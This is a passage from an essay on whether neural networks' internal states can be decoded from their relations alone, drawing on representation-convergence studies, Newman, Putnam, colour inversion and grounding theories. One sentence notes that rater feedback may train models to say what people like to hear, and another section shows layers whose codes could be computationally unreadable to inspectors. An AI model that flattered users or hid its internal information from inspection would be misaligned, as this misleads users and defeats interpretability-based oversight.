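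Huh and colleagues' own evidence came largely from 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar representations. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. More capable language models tended to agree more with the vision models.

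Comparisons between models' internal representations can give large models higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike, for two reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common similarity measures give higher scores to representations with more numbers in them, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

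Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures and recomputing the scores. They then counted only the part of each original score above a level that the shuffled data almost never exceeded. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models better on which items are close to each other, but the trend was weaker for how close those items are.

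Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour as its caption simply because there are few other cars. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

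To test this, they kept the 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The average overlap between the two lists of ten neighbours dropped from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35 to 62 per cent in collections of a million and 15 million items, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. When the lists grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of its items, the overlap between pictures and captions stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

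Koepke and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved agreement only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, and agreement was then still well below that between two vision models. They also compared 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly held on two of the older benchmarks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models agree more broadly than neighbour lists can show. The researchers linked all the items in each representation into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two models shared. These links connect distant groups of items as well as close neighbours. After a correction like Gröger and colleagues', more capable models still shared more links, but the trend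 flattened when the researchers also required the shared links to match in length.

The dispute doesn't undermine vec2vec's results, since nearly all of them concern translation between two text encoders, and models of the same kind agree much better than vision and language models do. Its results with CLIP, an encoder trained on both pictures and text, were weaker. Translation into CLIP's space found the right text at most 35 per cent of the time. Someone trying to read a vision model by comparing it with a language model might find enough shared structure to tell cars from dogs but, on Koepke and colleagues' evidence, probably not enough to tell one car from another.

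### Codes that are determined but unreadable

Shannon's calculation assumes the codebreaker has unlimited computing power. A ciphertext can contain enough information to identify the message uniquely and still be impossible to read in practice, and modern encryption depends on this. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls a system computationally secure if even the best algorithm for breaking it would take a very large number of steps.

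A neural network could in principle produce a code of this kind. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, describe a network that takes a prime p, a suitable base g and an exponent x, and outputs the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. If p is 23, g is 5 and x is 6, then 5⁶ is 15,625 and the remainder is 8. No other exponent from 1 to 22 gives 8, so someone who knows p and g can recover the 6 by trying them all. If p is well chosen and has many hundreds of digits, the remainder still determines the exponent uniquely, but no one has published a practical way to find it on a non-quantum computer.

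Marshall and Kirchner add the condition that the network's last layer holds only what the task requires, because a trace of the exponent left there might reveal it. Under this condition, any general procedure for decoding such layers quickly would also quickly solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is the task of finding the exponent. Most cryptographers believe that no fast method exists for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it.

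The argument shows that weights with this property exist. It is less certain that training would find them, and Marshall and Kirchner say only that the function is very likely learnable. The argument also applies only to one layer read by itself. An outsider who can record the whole network could read the exponent from the input, before the network transforms it.

Training can also discourage ordinary networks from using such compact codes. It often includes deliberate noise, such as switching off some units at random, and networks cope with this by storing information redundantly. Marshall and Kirchner found signs of redundancy in the networks they measured, and they find it somewhat surprising that researchers can so often read information from hidden layers with simple linear methods. Redundancy in messages is what makes a cipher breakable, but they leave open whether redundancy makes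 a layer as a whole easier to interpret.

Their second example uses public-key encryption, in which a public key locks a message and a private key unlocks it. A network that encrypts its input needs only the public key. Its last layer would then contain the whole message, but the network would have no practical way to read it. Any layers added to decrypt and use the message would need the private key in their weights, where an outsider with a copy of the network could look for it.

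## Whether relations among internal states settle what they represent

A person who knows the outline of Italy can read a map of it even after someone has erased the place names. She will recognise the boot, find Sicily at its toe, and put most of the names back. She needs no key to this particular map, because no other part of the coast has the same shape and neighbours. But a person who had never seen a map of Italy could not name any of it.

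Structuralists similarly hold that each of a system's states has its content because of its relations to the system's other states. Much of the debate concerns conscious experience. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* states the view as the claim that relations can individuate phenomenal character, which is what an experience is like for the person having it. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which a shade of red is the shade it is because of its relations to every other experience. For the digit classifier, the claim would be that an output stands for threes because of how it relates to the other nine outputs.

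### What a structure can and cannot identify

The mathematician Max Newman gave a still useful definition of "same structure" in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one-to-one so that the first system's relation holds between two members exactly when the second system's relation holds between their partners. His example was a group of people and a drawing with one dot per person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

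Suppose Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Carl, but Ann and Carl have never met. A drawing of this has three named dots in a row, joined by two lines. If someone erases the names, a reader who knows who is acquainted with whom can tell that the middle dot is Bob, but not which end is Ann, because swapping Ann and Carl leaves every relation unchanged. A relabelling that leaves every relation unchanged is called an *automorphism*, and leaving everyone in place also counts as one. This drawing therefore has two automorphisms, and two of the six possible ways to write in the names fit what the reader knows.

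Newman considered a ring of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A. The reader can't identify anyone in it. She can start at any of the four dots and go round in either direction, so eight of the 24 ways to write in the names fit. He also drew a star, in which the only links are between one member and each of the other three. The reader can identify the centre, but the names of the other three can be arranged in six ways.

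If all pairings of names with dots are equally likely at the start, and the reader knows the relations among the people, the uncertainty that remains is

H(I|R) = log₂ |Aut|,

where |Aut| is the number of automorphisms. That is one bit for the row, three bits for the ring and about 2.6 bits for the star. It is zero if the only automorphism is the one that leaves everything in place.

A few labels can remove the remaining ambiguity. If the reader of the ring learns which dot is A, two arrangements remain, because B and D could still be swapped. Also learning which dot is B leaves only one. In the star, labelling the centre doesn't help, because the reader could already identify it.

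Relations that come in degrees make symmetry rarer. Three towns that lie 10, 20 and 25 kilometres apart can't trade places without changing a distance. Two towns always can, because distance is the same in both directions.

### Matching shuffled networks

Lässig tested whether the ten outputs of a digit classifier are asymmetric enough for a reader to identify them all. He trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and another 1,000 with dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the middle-layer units at each training step. He left 1,000 more untrained for comparison.

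Each output unit has 50 incoming weights. To compare two outputs, Lässig computed the cosine similarity of their lists of weights, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the lists make no difference. The similarities of all pairs of outputs form a ten-by-ten table, like a table of distances between ten towns.

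He then averaged the tables of five networks whose output labels he knew, and used the average as a reference. For each of ten other networks, he shuffled the outputs, tried all 3,628,800 orderings, and kept the one whose table differed least from the reference:

σ̂ = argmin_σ ‖G_ref − P_σ G_test P_σᵀ‖.

G_ref and G_test are the two tables, P_σ puts the test network's outputs in the order σ, and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Lässig also trained a second network, the learned decoder, to use the same kind of table to identify which digit a single output represents. He used 800 networks for training and 200 others for testing.

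| Training of the classifiers | Outputs identified by matching | Outputs identified by the learned decoder | Ambiguity reduction for outputs (at least) | R² for pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% | 1.000 | 0.695 |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% | 0.122 | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | about 10% | 0.001 | about 0 |

Guessing would identify 10 per cent of the outputs. In networks trained with dropout, the correct ordering fitted the reference much better than any other, whereas many wrong orderings fitted almost as well after standard training. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally accurately, so a network can recognise digits well even when its outputs are hard to identify. Lässig suggests that dropout stops an output from relying on a few units, so that outputs for similar digits come to share features and each output gets a distinctive set of similarities.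 He didn't test this explanation.

The perfect score comes from only ten networks. A method that failed on one network in five would still score perfectly on ten about 11 per cent of the time.

Two further tests agree with what the small graphs suggest. The learned decoder did much worse when Lässig gave it only the similarities between one output and the other nine, not those among the nine. He also repeated the matching with smaller sets of outputs from the dropout networks. Accuracy rose from exactly chance (50 per cent) with two outputs, where swapping them leaves their similarity unchanged, to ten times chance with all ten. The ambiguity between two outputs is specific to this measure, though. Cosine similarity discards the lengths of the lists of weights, and the comparison ignores the rest of the network, so a reader who used either might still tell the two outputs apart.

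In a second experiment, Lässig shuffled the 784 inputs and tried to recover where each pixel sits in the picture. There were too many orderings to check, so he trained a decoder to predict each pixel's distance from the centre. Its predictions accounted for 84.4% of the variation in distance (R² = 0.844). This time standard training gave better results than dropout, and he offers no firm explanation. The decoder may have succeeded partly because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so pixels near the border are nearly always black. Distance from the centre is also easier to predict than position. Rotating a picture by a quarter turn or mirroring it leaves every distance unchanged, so a decoder could score perfectly without distinguishing left from right.

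### The ambiguity score

Lässig converts these results into an ambiguity reduction score, the fraction of the initial uncertainty that a reader can remove:

ARS = 1 − H(I|R,C) / H_max.

For a single output, the initial uncertainty H_max is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. C is the context that the decoder takes for granted. He couldn't measure the remaining uncertainty directly, so he used Fano's inequality, which turns a decoder's accuracy A among K options into an upper limit:

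H(I|R,C) ≤ h(A) + (1 − A) log₂(K − 1), where h(A) = −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂(1 − A).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the decoder's guess is right. The second allows for any of the other K − 1 options being correct when the guess is wrong. For standard training, A is 0.383, so the limit is 0.96 + 1.96 = 2.92 bits. This means at least 0.4 of the original 3.32 bits of uncertainty have been removed, which gives a score of 0.12. The true score could be higher, since a better decoder might extract more from the same table.

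The scores for pixel distance are harder to interpret because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its unit. Lässig measures distance in standard deviations, and his formula gives 0.654 for an R² of 0.844. If he had measured in pixels, the same predictions would have scored about 0.33. R² doesn't depend on the unit, so it is the better guide here.

### What the labelled networks supply

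Suppose someone had swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all five reference networks. The matching procedure would then label the threes of every dropout network as sevens. The mistake would be undetectable from the similarities, because the orderings the procedure found would fit exactly as well as before.

Matching therefore establishes which outputs correspond across networks, and it could do that without labels. The link from each group of corresponding outputs to a digit comes entirely from outside, but it only has to be supplied once. If shuffled networks had nothing in common, a reader would need another 21.8 bits for each one, whereas Lässig's reference could serve for any number of similar networks. Matching also worked when the reference networks had middle layers of a different size or number.

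Lässig's results support his reply that the decoder discovers structure rather than imposing it. A reference built from five networks correctly identified the outputs of ten others, which an arbitrary convention could not have done.

The labels are still needed, unless knowledge of handwriting could replace them. If fours and nines look alike, the weights of their outputs might be similar, and someone who knew how alike all the digits look could use those similarities to interpret a single network without any labelled reference networks. Lässig didn't try this. The reader would still be relying on outside knowledge of digits, as a codebreaker relies on knowledge of English.

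The perfect score also assumes a reader who already knows the context C, including that the network classifies MNIST digits. As evidence that a decoder could infer this too, Lässig trained one to distinguish MNIST networks from networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time with dropout and 84.3 per cent with standard training. But this decoder chose between only two datasets, and it learned from networks already labelled with the correct dataset. A decoder for many kinds of network would need labels for all of them.

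### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman replied that they would then know almost nothing. If they can say only that *some* relation gives the world the structure W, their statement is true of any world with enough things in it, since "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W".

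Suppose ten coins in a drawer are numbered from 1 to 10, and two coins count as "0.4 alike" whenever the classifier's outputs with the same numbers have a cosine similarity of 0.4. If the other values are defined in the same way, the coins have exactly the structure of the classifier's outputs. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* presents the general result as a theorem that a collection can carry any structure with the same number of members. A claim about an unspecified relation therefore conveys only how many things there are.

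An obvious defence is to exclude relations that somebody has made up by listing pairs. Newman answered with four events named a, α, β and γ. The relation that joins a to each of the others can be defined by listing pairs, but the same pairs are also joined by the relation "named in letters of different alphabets", which is genuine, though trivial. The defender could then insist that only important relations count. Newman argued that ranking relations by importance requires knowing more about them than which things they join, and Russell's theory ruled out such knowledge. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as which events are next to each other in the causal order.

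Lässig's comparison of networks survives this objection because cosine similarity between weights is a definite relation that he chose in advance. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* defends studies that compare brains with experiences on the same grounds. These studies compare similarity between experiences with distance between patterns of neural activity, rather than with any relation that happens to fit, although choosing the right measure of neural distance is difficult.

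The objection applies again at the step from outputs to digits, because digits can be compared in more than one way. A 3 looks like an 8, but in numerical order it comes between 2 and 4. Matching the table of output similarities to how close the digits are in value would also produce an ordering, probably a different one. A reader who knows that the outputs respond to pictures will choose similarity of shape, but this relies on a fact about how the network is connected to the world, which the table doesn't contain.

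Kleiner thinks that a stricter definition of structure solves the problem for conscious experience. Roughly, a relation belongs to an experience only if something in the experience stays when a change preserves the relation and disappears when a change breaks it. If two shades seem similar, for example, the felt similarity should last through changes that keep them similar and vanish when one of them turns into a contrasting colour. He developed this test with Tim Ludwig in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), where they also use it to rule out ascribing incompatible structures to the same experience. An invented relation such as "0.4 alike" would fail the test unless something in the experience corresponded to it.

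Kleiner acknowledges that the test can't distinguish an asymmetric structure from a richer one made by adding relations to it. The test distinguishes relations by their automorphisms, and an asymmetric structure has only the automorphism that leaves everything in place, so adding relations doesn't change its automorphisms. This limit is awkward for structuralists because only asymmetric structures let a reader identify every element.

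In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis sides with Russell more directly. He argues that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative, and that such knowledge may be the most anyone can hope for.

### Putnam's cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam later applied the same kind of reasoning to language. In a small world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, we could swap what "cat" and "cherry" refer to, and likewise "mat" and "tree". "The cat is on the mat" would still be true, because the cherry is on the tree.

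In this example the swap is an automorphism of "on", so that word can keep its meaning. Putnam's argument also works on structures with no symmetry, because it reinterprets the relations along with the things. Let π be any rearrangement of the things in the world. If a word used to apply to x, let it now apply to π(x), and let "on" now hold between π(x) and π(y) exactly when it used to hold between x and y. Every sentence then keeps its truth value. Someone could therefore label the ten outputs in any order and still truthfully say "the three is more like the eight than the one", provided that she also changed what she meant by "like".

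According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam used the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity and didn't believe that words lack definite reference. The realism he attacked holds that even an ideal theory, one that agrees with every possible observation, might be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument, apart from some mathematical detail, and explains where he thinks it fails.

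Lewis begins with a case in which a description fixes what a name refers to. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the name refers to that person because the rest of the detective's language already has its meaning. The method fails when someone tries to fix the reference of every word at once by requiring only that the whole theory be true, because far too many interpretations meet that requirement. Similarly, in the ring of four acquaintances, two labels were enough to identify the other two people, but with no labels the reader could identify nobody.

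Many philosophers would add a causal condition, so that "cat" refers to cats partly because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answers that this condition is "just more theory", since the word "cause" can also be reinterpreted. Lewis replies that the condition requires a correct interpretation to respect the actual causal links, not just to make a sentence about causes come out true. If cats do stand in the right causal relation to the word, reinterpreting "cause" doesn't change that.

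Lewis's preferred constraint is that some things and classes are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone says about them. The class of cats, for example, is far more natural than a class containing the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and somebody's left shoe. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making people's theory true with assigning natural referents to its words.

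Either constraint would rule out most of Putnam's rearrangements, but both rely on facts outside the speaker's head, as Lewis accepts. A structuralist about networks who adopts one of them has a good reason to prefer some interpretations over others, but can no longer claim that relations among internal states are enough to settle what those states represent. Restricting attention to causal relations inside the network doesn't avoid this problem, because it establishes which structure the network has without establishing which things in the world that structure should be matched with.

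### Could two people see colours the other way round?

Human colour vision is a hard case for structuralism because its structure is unusually well known. John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and Locke thought nobody could discover the difference. If he was right, the relations among colour experiences don't settle what any of them is like.

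The Natural Color System, a standard way to arrange colours, places red, yellow, green and blue at equal distances around a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. These hues are called unique because each has a shade that doesn't look like a mixture of other hues. They form a ring with the same symmetries as the ring of Newman's acquaintances. Half a turn swaps red with green and blue with yellow, so unique hues still fill the four positions. An eighth of a turn would put orange, a mixture, in the place of pure red, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that people's behaviour would presumably reveal such a shift.

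Including lightness and vividness breaks the symmetry. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose colours were rotated half a turn would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows". People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she could not tell apart some bluish reds that others see as different.

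Palmer proposed three inversions that avoid the problem with yellow. One reverses red and green, another reverses blue and yellow together with black and white, and the third makes all these reversals. Each still faces difficulties. The unequal number of hues is a problem for reversing red and green, and dark yellow looks brown, a quite different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Normal human colour vision therefore probably has no exact symmetry.

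Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) argues that many other transformations survive Palmer's constraints, and that the asymmetries are accidents of the human visual system. Sydney Shoemaker pointed to people who see only black, white and grey, whose colours could be reversed. Ned Block argued that the mere possibility of creatures with a symmetrical range of colours is enough to raise the problem. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that no such creature is possible, because every range of perceptible qualities must be asymmetrical. The answer also depends on which relations are counted. The circle of hues has symmetries that the full three-dimensional arrangement lacks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* warns against assuming that exactly one colour space is the real one.

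Complete asymmetry would mean that the familiar colours can't trade places without disturbing a relation. It wouldn't rule out a person whose experiences had the same relations to one another but included none of the familiar colours, just as coins can take on the structure of a network's outputs. A strong structuralist will answer that this describes no real difference, since a colour is nothing more than its place among the others. But that claim is the one in dispute, and measurements of similarity can't settle it.

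*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* suggests that integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, can supply what purely relational accounts lack. The theory holds that each experience has a structure of its own, whatever its relations to other experiences, and those relations would then depend on the structure of each experience. Kleiner regards the theory as a clear example of Newman's problem, because it calculates an elaborate mathematical structure for a system but does not interpret that structure in terms of what the system experiences. Under the usual definition of structure, its claim therefore conveys only the number of elements.

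People can partly solve this problem by pointing. One person shows another a ripe tomato and says "red", and both know which part of the structure the speaker means. Kleiner argues that this method fails for non-human systems, because animals have no suitable language and large language models don't use words the way people do.

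## Whether the network's own use of a state supplies the decoding rule

A network cannot point at an object such as a tomato, but its parts respond to one another. One proposal treats the way later layers respond to a state as the rule for decoding it. On this view, the regress of decoding rules ends there, and nobody has to state the rule because it is built into the network's connections.

### A code and its reader change together

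Consider a small network that receives the contents of a shopping basket. Its middle layer has two units, and their activation h lists the number of apples and the number of pears. Three apples and one pear give h = (3, 1). The next layer produces two outputs with the weights

W = [2, 1; 1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, the price in euros if an apple costs two euros and a pear costs one. The second is 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2, the number by which apples outnumber pears.

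An engineer can re-encode the middle layer by multiplying the weights that lead into it by a matrix A, so that the layer produces Ah instead of h. With

A = [1, 2; 1, 3],

the same basket gives Ah = (3 + 2, 3 + 3) = (5, 6). If she leaves the next layer alone, its outputs change to 16 and −1. She can prevent this by replacing W with W times the inverse of A:

WA⁻¹ = [2, 1; 1, −1] × [3, −2; −1, 1] = [5, −3; 4, −3].

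The outputs are still 5 × 5 − 3 × 6 = 7 and 4 × 5 − 3 × 6 = 2. They match the original outputs for every basket because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

The original network has a unit that counts apples. In the altered network, one middle-layer unit gives the apples plus twice the pears, and the other gives the apples plus three times the pears, so neither counts apples. Any invertible matrix would have worked in place of A, so the activation (5, 6) alone doesn't determine how to read it, and neither do the next layer's weights alone. The encoding and those weights together determine what the network does with a basket.

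Most real layers allow fewer changes of this kind, because their units apply a fixed function to each sum. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, mixing units together generally alters the output. The engineer can still swap two units, or double the weights into one unit and halve the weights out of it.

The reader also determines which differences between states matter. If the rest of the network uses only the price, then three apples and one pear have the same effect as two apples and three pears, because both cost seven euros. The activation still carries information about the number of apples, but for this reader it stands at most for the price. Pohl and colleagues distinguish a state's sensitivity to a feature from its functionality, meaning that later processing uses the information. In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple, and activity related to its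 ripeness spills over into a brain area that has no role in the decision. A recording from that area would show sensitivity to ripeness, but the activity there would lack functionality.

All of this concerns how one state leads to another. The network turns (3, 1) into (7, 2) but contains nothing about euros, and its outputs need labels just as the digit classifier's ten outputs do.

### A code that encodes its own reader

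The genetic code is a physical example of a code whose reader belongs to the same system. A cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA, and a structure called a ribosome reads the copy three chemical letters at a time, adding one amino acid to a growing protein for most triplets. The pairing of triplets with amino acids depends on adaptor molecules, which match a triplet at one end and hold an amino acid at the other, and on the enzymes that load them. In 1962, François Chapeville and colleagues chemically converted the amino acid cysteine into alanine while it was attached to its adaptor. The ribosome then inserted alanine at triplets that normally specify cysteine, so a change to the reader changed the protein even though the RNA stayed the same.

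The pairing varies even within the human body. The triplet UGA normally ends a protein, but in mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan. In principle, a biologist could swap the roles of two triplets throughout a genome, change the adaptors to match, and get the same proteins, just as the engineer got the same outputs.

DNA includes the genes for the adaptors, the enzymes and the parts of the ribosome, so it encodes its own reader. But DNA alone in a test tube produces no proteins. Karl Popper pointed out in 1974 that a cell can translate the code only with the help of things that earlier translation produced. A new cell gets around this circle by inheriting working ribosomes from its parent, much as each version of Thompson's compiler inherited the number 11 from the version before. (How the first ribosomes arose is a question about the origin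 of life.)

John von Neumann's design for a machine that reproduces itself separated the plan from the apparatus that interprets it. Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, explains that the physicist Howard Pattee used the term "semantic closure" for organisms that interpret their own symbols to keep building their bodies. Cariani adds that such closure is always partial, because an organism depends on continuously exchanging matter and information with its surroundings.

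Semantic closure gives some support to the idea that a system can contain both a code and its reader, but the genetic code has an advantage that a neural network lacks. The cell contains both the triplet and the alanine it stands for, which the cell can add to a protein. The classifier contains no sevens, only numbers that tend to rise when someone outside presents a picture of one.

### Who knows both ends of the code?

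Mark Bickhard thinks the problem is treating representations as codes at all. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for someone who already knows the letter. One code can get its content from another, but the chain has to end in something that has content of its own. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* concludes that it is logically incoherent to suppose that representation consists of encodings at the most basic level. Mirski and Bickhard (2019) call this supposition "encodingism" and argue that it damages any model of cognition that adopts it, not just models of the brain.

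In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the neuroscientist Romain Brette similarly argued that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. When a neuron's firing rate varies with the tilt of a bar on a screen, experimenters conclude that the neuron codes for orientation. They can work back from the rate to the tilt because they have recorded the rate at each tilt and know what else was on the screen. The animal has no such record, and a change in contrast might produce the same rate as a change in tilt.

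Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, compares the neuron to a thermometer without markings, which, like the lamp with the forgotten coin toss, carries information that is useless to a reader who doesn't know the rule. He thinks organisms have to learn from relations between their actions and their sensations instead. In an analogy he borrows from Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, a monster has mixed up all the cables between an underwater vessel's cabin and its sensors and motors. The crew can still find out which readings change when they operate the controls.

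In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) responded to published commentaries by several neuroscientists and philosophers. Gallistel argued that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract the sun's direction from its intended course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette answered that behaviour shows only that the animal acts as if it did the subtraction. This answer is weaker for artificial networks, because anyone with a copy can inspect their weights. In the shopping network, the weights 1 and −1 in the second row of W do subtract pears from apples.

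De Wit and colleagues accepted that an experimenter's ability to decode a signal proves little, and proposed asking what the brain itself can decode. Brette replied that decoding literally means turning a signal back into the original message, whereas a brain turns its activity into more activity. The same is true of the shopping network, whose next layer turns (3, 1) into prices and differences rather than fruit. Lehky and Sereno suggested that relations among the responses of many neurons could form an "intrinsic" code. Brette objected that the responses merely have these relations, and that only an observer can notice them. A later layer could be said to notice them in a modest sense if its output depended on how two activations are related, but that would again be a case of use.

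Brette also objects that neural codes change over time. Many sensory neurons respond less and less to a constant stimulus, so the rest of the brain would have to adjust how it interprets their responses without independent access to the stimulus. A trained network largely avoids this problem because training adjusts the code and the parts of the network that use it together, and both then stay fixed.

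Cisek's commentary comes closest to the proposal that use supplies the decoding rule. He suggested that neural activity represents in a pragmatic sense, by guiding an animal's interaction with the world rather than describing it. Brette is sympathetic to this approach but concedes that it raises more questions than it answers. Brette's criticism is therefore compatible with calling later layers readers, as long as "reading" a state means responding to it rather than knowing what it stands for.

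### Ending the homunculus regress by reconstruction

If every internal representation needed someone to understand it, the head would have to contain a little person, or homunculus, to watch them. The homunculus would need representations in its own head, and a second homunculus to understand those. The philosopher Daniel Dennett ridiculed the first step of this regress as the "Cartesian theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an audience.

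A proposal by Lőrincz, in *Intelligent Encoding and Economical Communication in the Visual Stream*, reverses the roles. It is the input that makes sense, and it does so when the network can rebuild it from an internal representation. The network runs a loop:

1. It multiplies the hidden representation h by a memory matrix Q to produce a reconstruction of the input.
2. It subtracts the reconstruction from the real input x, which leaves an error e = x − Qh.
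3. It multiplies the error by a second matrix W, adds the result to h, and starts again.

The loop settles when the correction We reaches zero. Suppose the memory holds one pattern, in which the second input is twice the first. Then Q is the column (1, 2), and the best matching W is the row (0.2, 0.4). The input (3, 6) gives h = 3 and a perfect reconstruction. The input (3, 1) gives h = 1 and the reconstruction (1, 2), leaving an error of (2, −1) that no further correction can remove. The size of the remaining error measures how badly the input fits the memory, without anyone having to interpret h.

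In Lőrincz's simulations, nine small networks each received a 6-by-6-pixel patch from a picture of horizontal and vertical bars. A higher network combined their hidden representations and sent corrections back, which helped fill in parts of bars that were missing from the input.

Reconstruction removes the homunculus, because a finite loop does the checking, but it doesn't remove the need for a key. If someone multiplies the hidden number by ten and divides Q by ten, the loop rebuilds the same inputs from a different code. The inputs are also only numbers. The loop would settle in the same way whether (3, 6) came from two pixels or two pressure sensors, so even a perfect reconstruction cannot show what the network has reconstructed.

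### What a history of use adds

A state's missing link to the world might come from what causes it. But causal connections are too common for one alone to amount to representation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, give the example of a row of dominoes. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it also makes the third fall. The second tile's fall therefore carries information and has an effect that depends on that information, yet calling it a representation of the first adds nothing. A representation must also be able to occur without the thing it represents, and to be wrong.

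The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a state that indicates something can also be in error by appealing to the state's history. On his account, a state represents what it indicates if it acquired its control over behaviour *because* it indicated that. Suppose a middle unit of the digit classifier responds to a horizontal stroke at the top of the picture, and training strengthens its connection to the output for sevens because it does. The unit then has the function of indicating such strokes, and it misrepresents when a smudge activates it. The decoding key is therefore what the unit indicated in the past, while training gave it its role.

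Ruth Millikan starts with the consumer, the mechanism that uses the state. On her view, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed on the past occasions that explain why the consumer exists. Her view differs from a purely indicator-based view in the case of certain bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming north along the field takes them down into water with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets indicate the direction of the field, but the bacteria need low-oxygen water, so for Millikan the magnets' alignment represents where that water is. If a researcher uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, the bacteria's magnets still indicate the local field correctly but, on Millikan's view, misrepresent the location of low-oxygen water.

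Millikan's account could partly solve the problem of the sloppy seven that triggers the output for ones. If the classifier sorts letters by postcode and engineers keep only the versions that send mail to the right towns, the output has a history of success with ones and not with sloppy sevens. But the decoding key then lies in the postal system and its past deliveries, because the network's weights do not record where the letters went.

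Stevan Harnad put more emphasis on present abilities. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compared a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols. His remedy was to connect some basic symbols to the capacity to recognise things through the senses. A system that could already pick out horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad later called learning from descriptions "linguistic theft", in contrast to the "sensorimotor toil" of learning a category by trial and error. A model trained only on text has had no chance to learn categories through the senses, so on his view its words lack the basic layer that would ground the others. For Harnad, the decoding key is the system's working connection to its environment, and how the system acquired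 that connection matters little.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a different view of language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and hold that the important one is reference, a connection between internal states and things in the world. On their account, a state has this connection if it carries information about the world and has a history of selection for doing so. Human-written text carries information about the world, and further training, in which people rate a model's answers, can favour true answers. Mollo and Millière therefore think that some language models already have grounded states, and that cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Their argument is weaker if raters prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones, because training then selects states for tracking what people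 like to hear.

### Identical networks with different pasts

Ordinary training can produce identical networks with different histories. Suppose one company trains a classifier on handwritten digits. Another trains one to transcribe a private script that uses the same ten shapes as letters, so that the shape 7 stands for the sound L. By chance, the second company's image files match the first's pixel for pixel. Both companies number their outputs in the same order and start with the same random weights. Training uses only pixel values and output numbers, so if both companies follow the same steps, their networks end up with the same 42,200 weights. In both networks, the fourth output is highest for the shape 7.

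| Account | Where the key lies | Does the fourth output have the same content in both? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring alone | Inside the network | Yes, but only as a role in producing scores |
| Dretske | In the history of training | No, unless both outputs represent only the shape |
| Millikan | In the history of successful use | No, if one output guided sorting by digit and the other transcription |
| Harnad | In the present link to the environment | Yes, if both receive pictures through the same kind of scanner |
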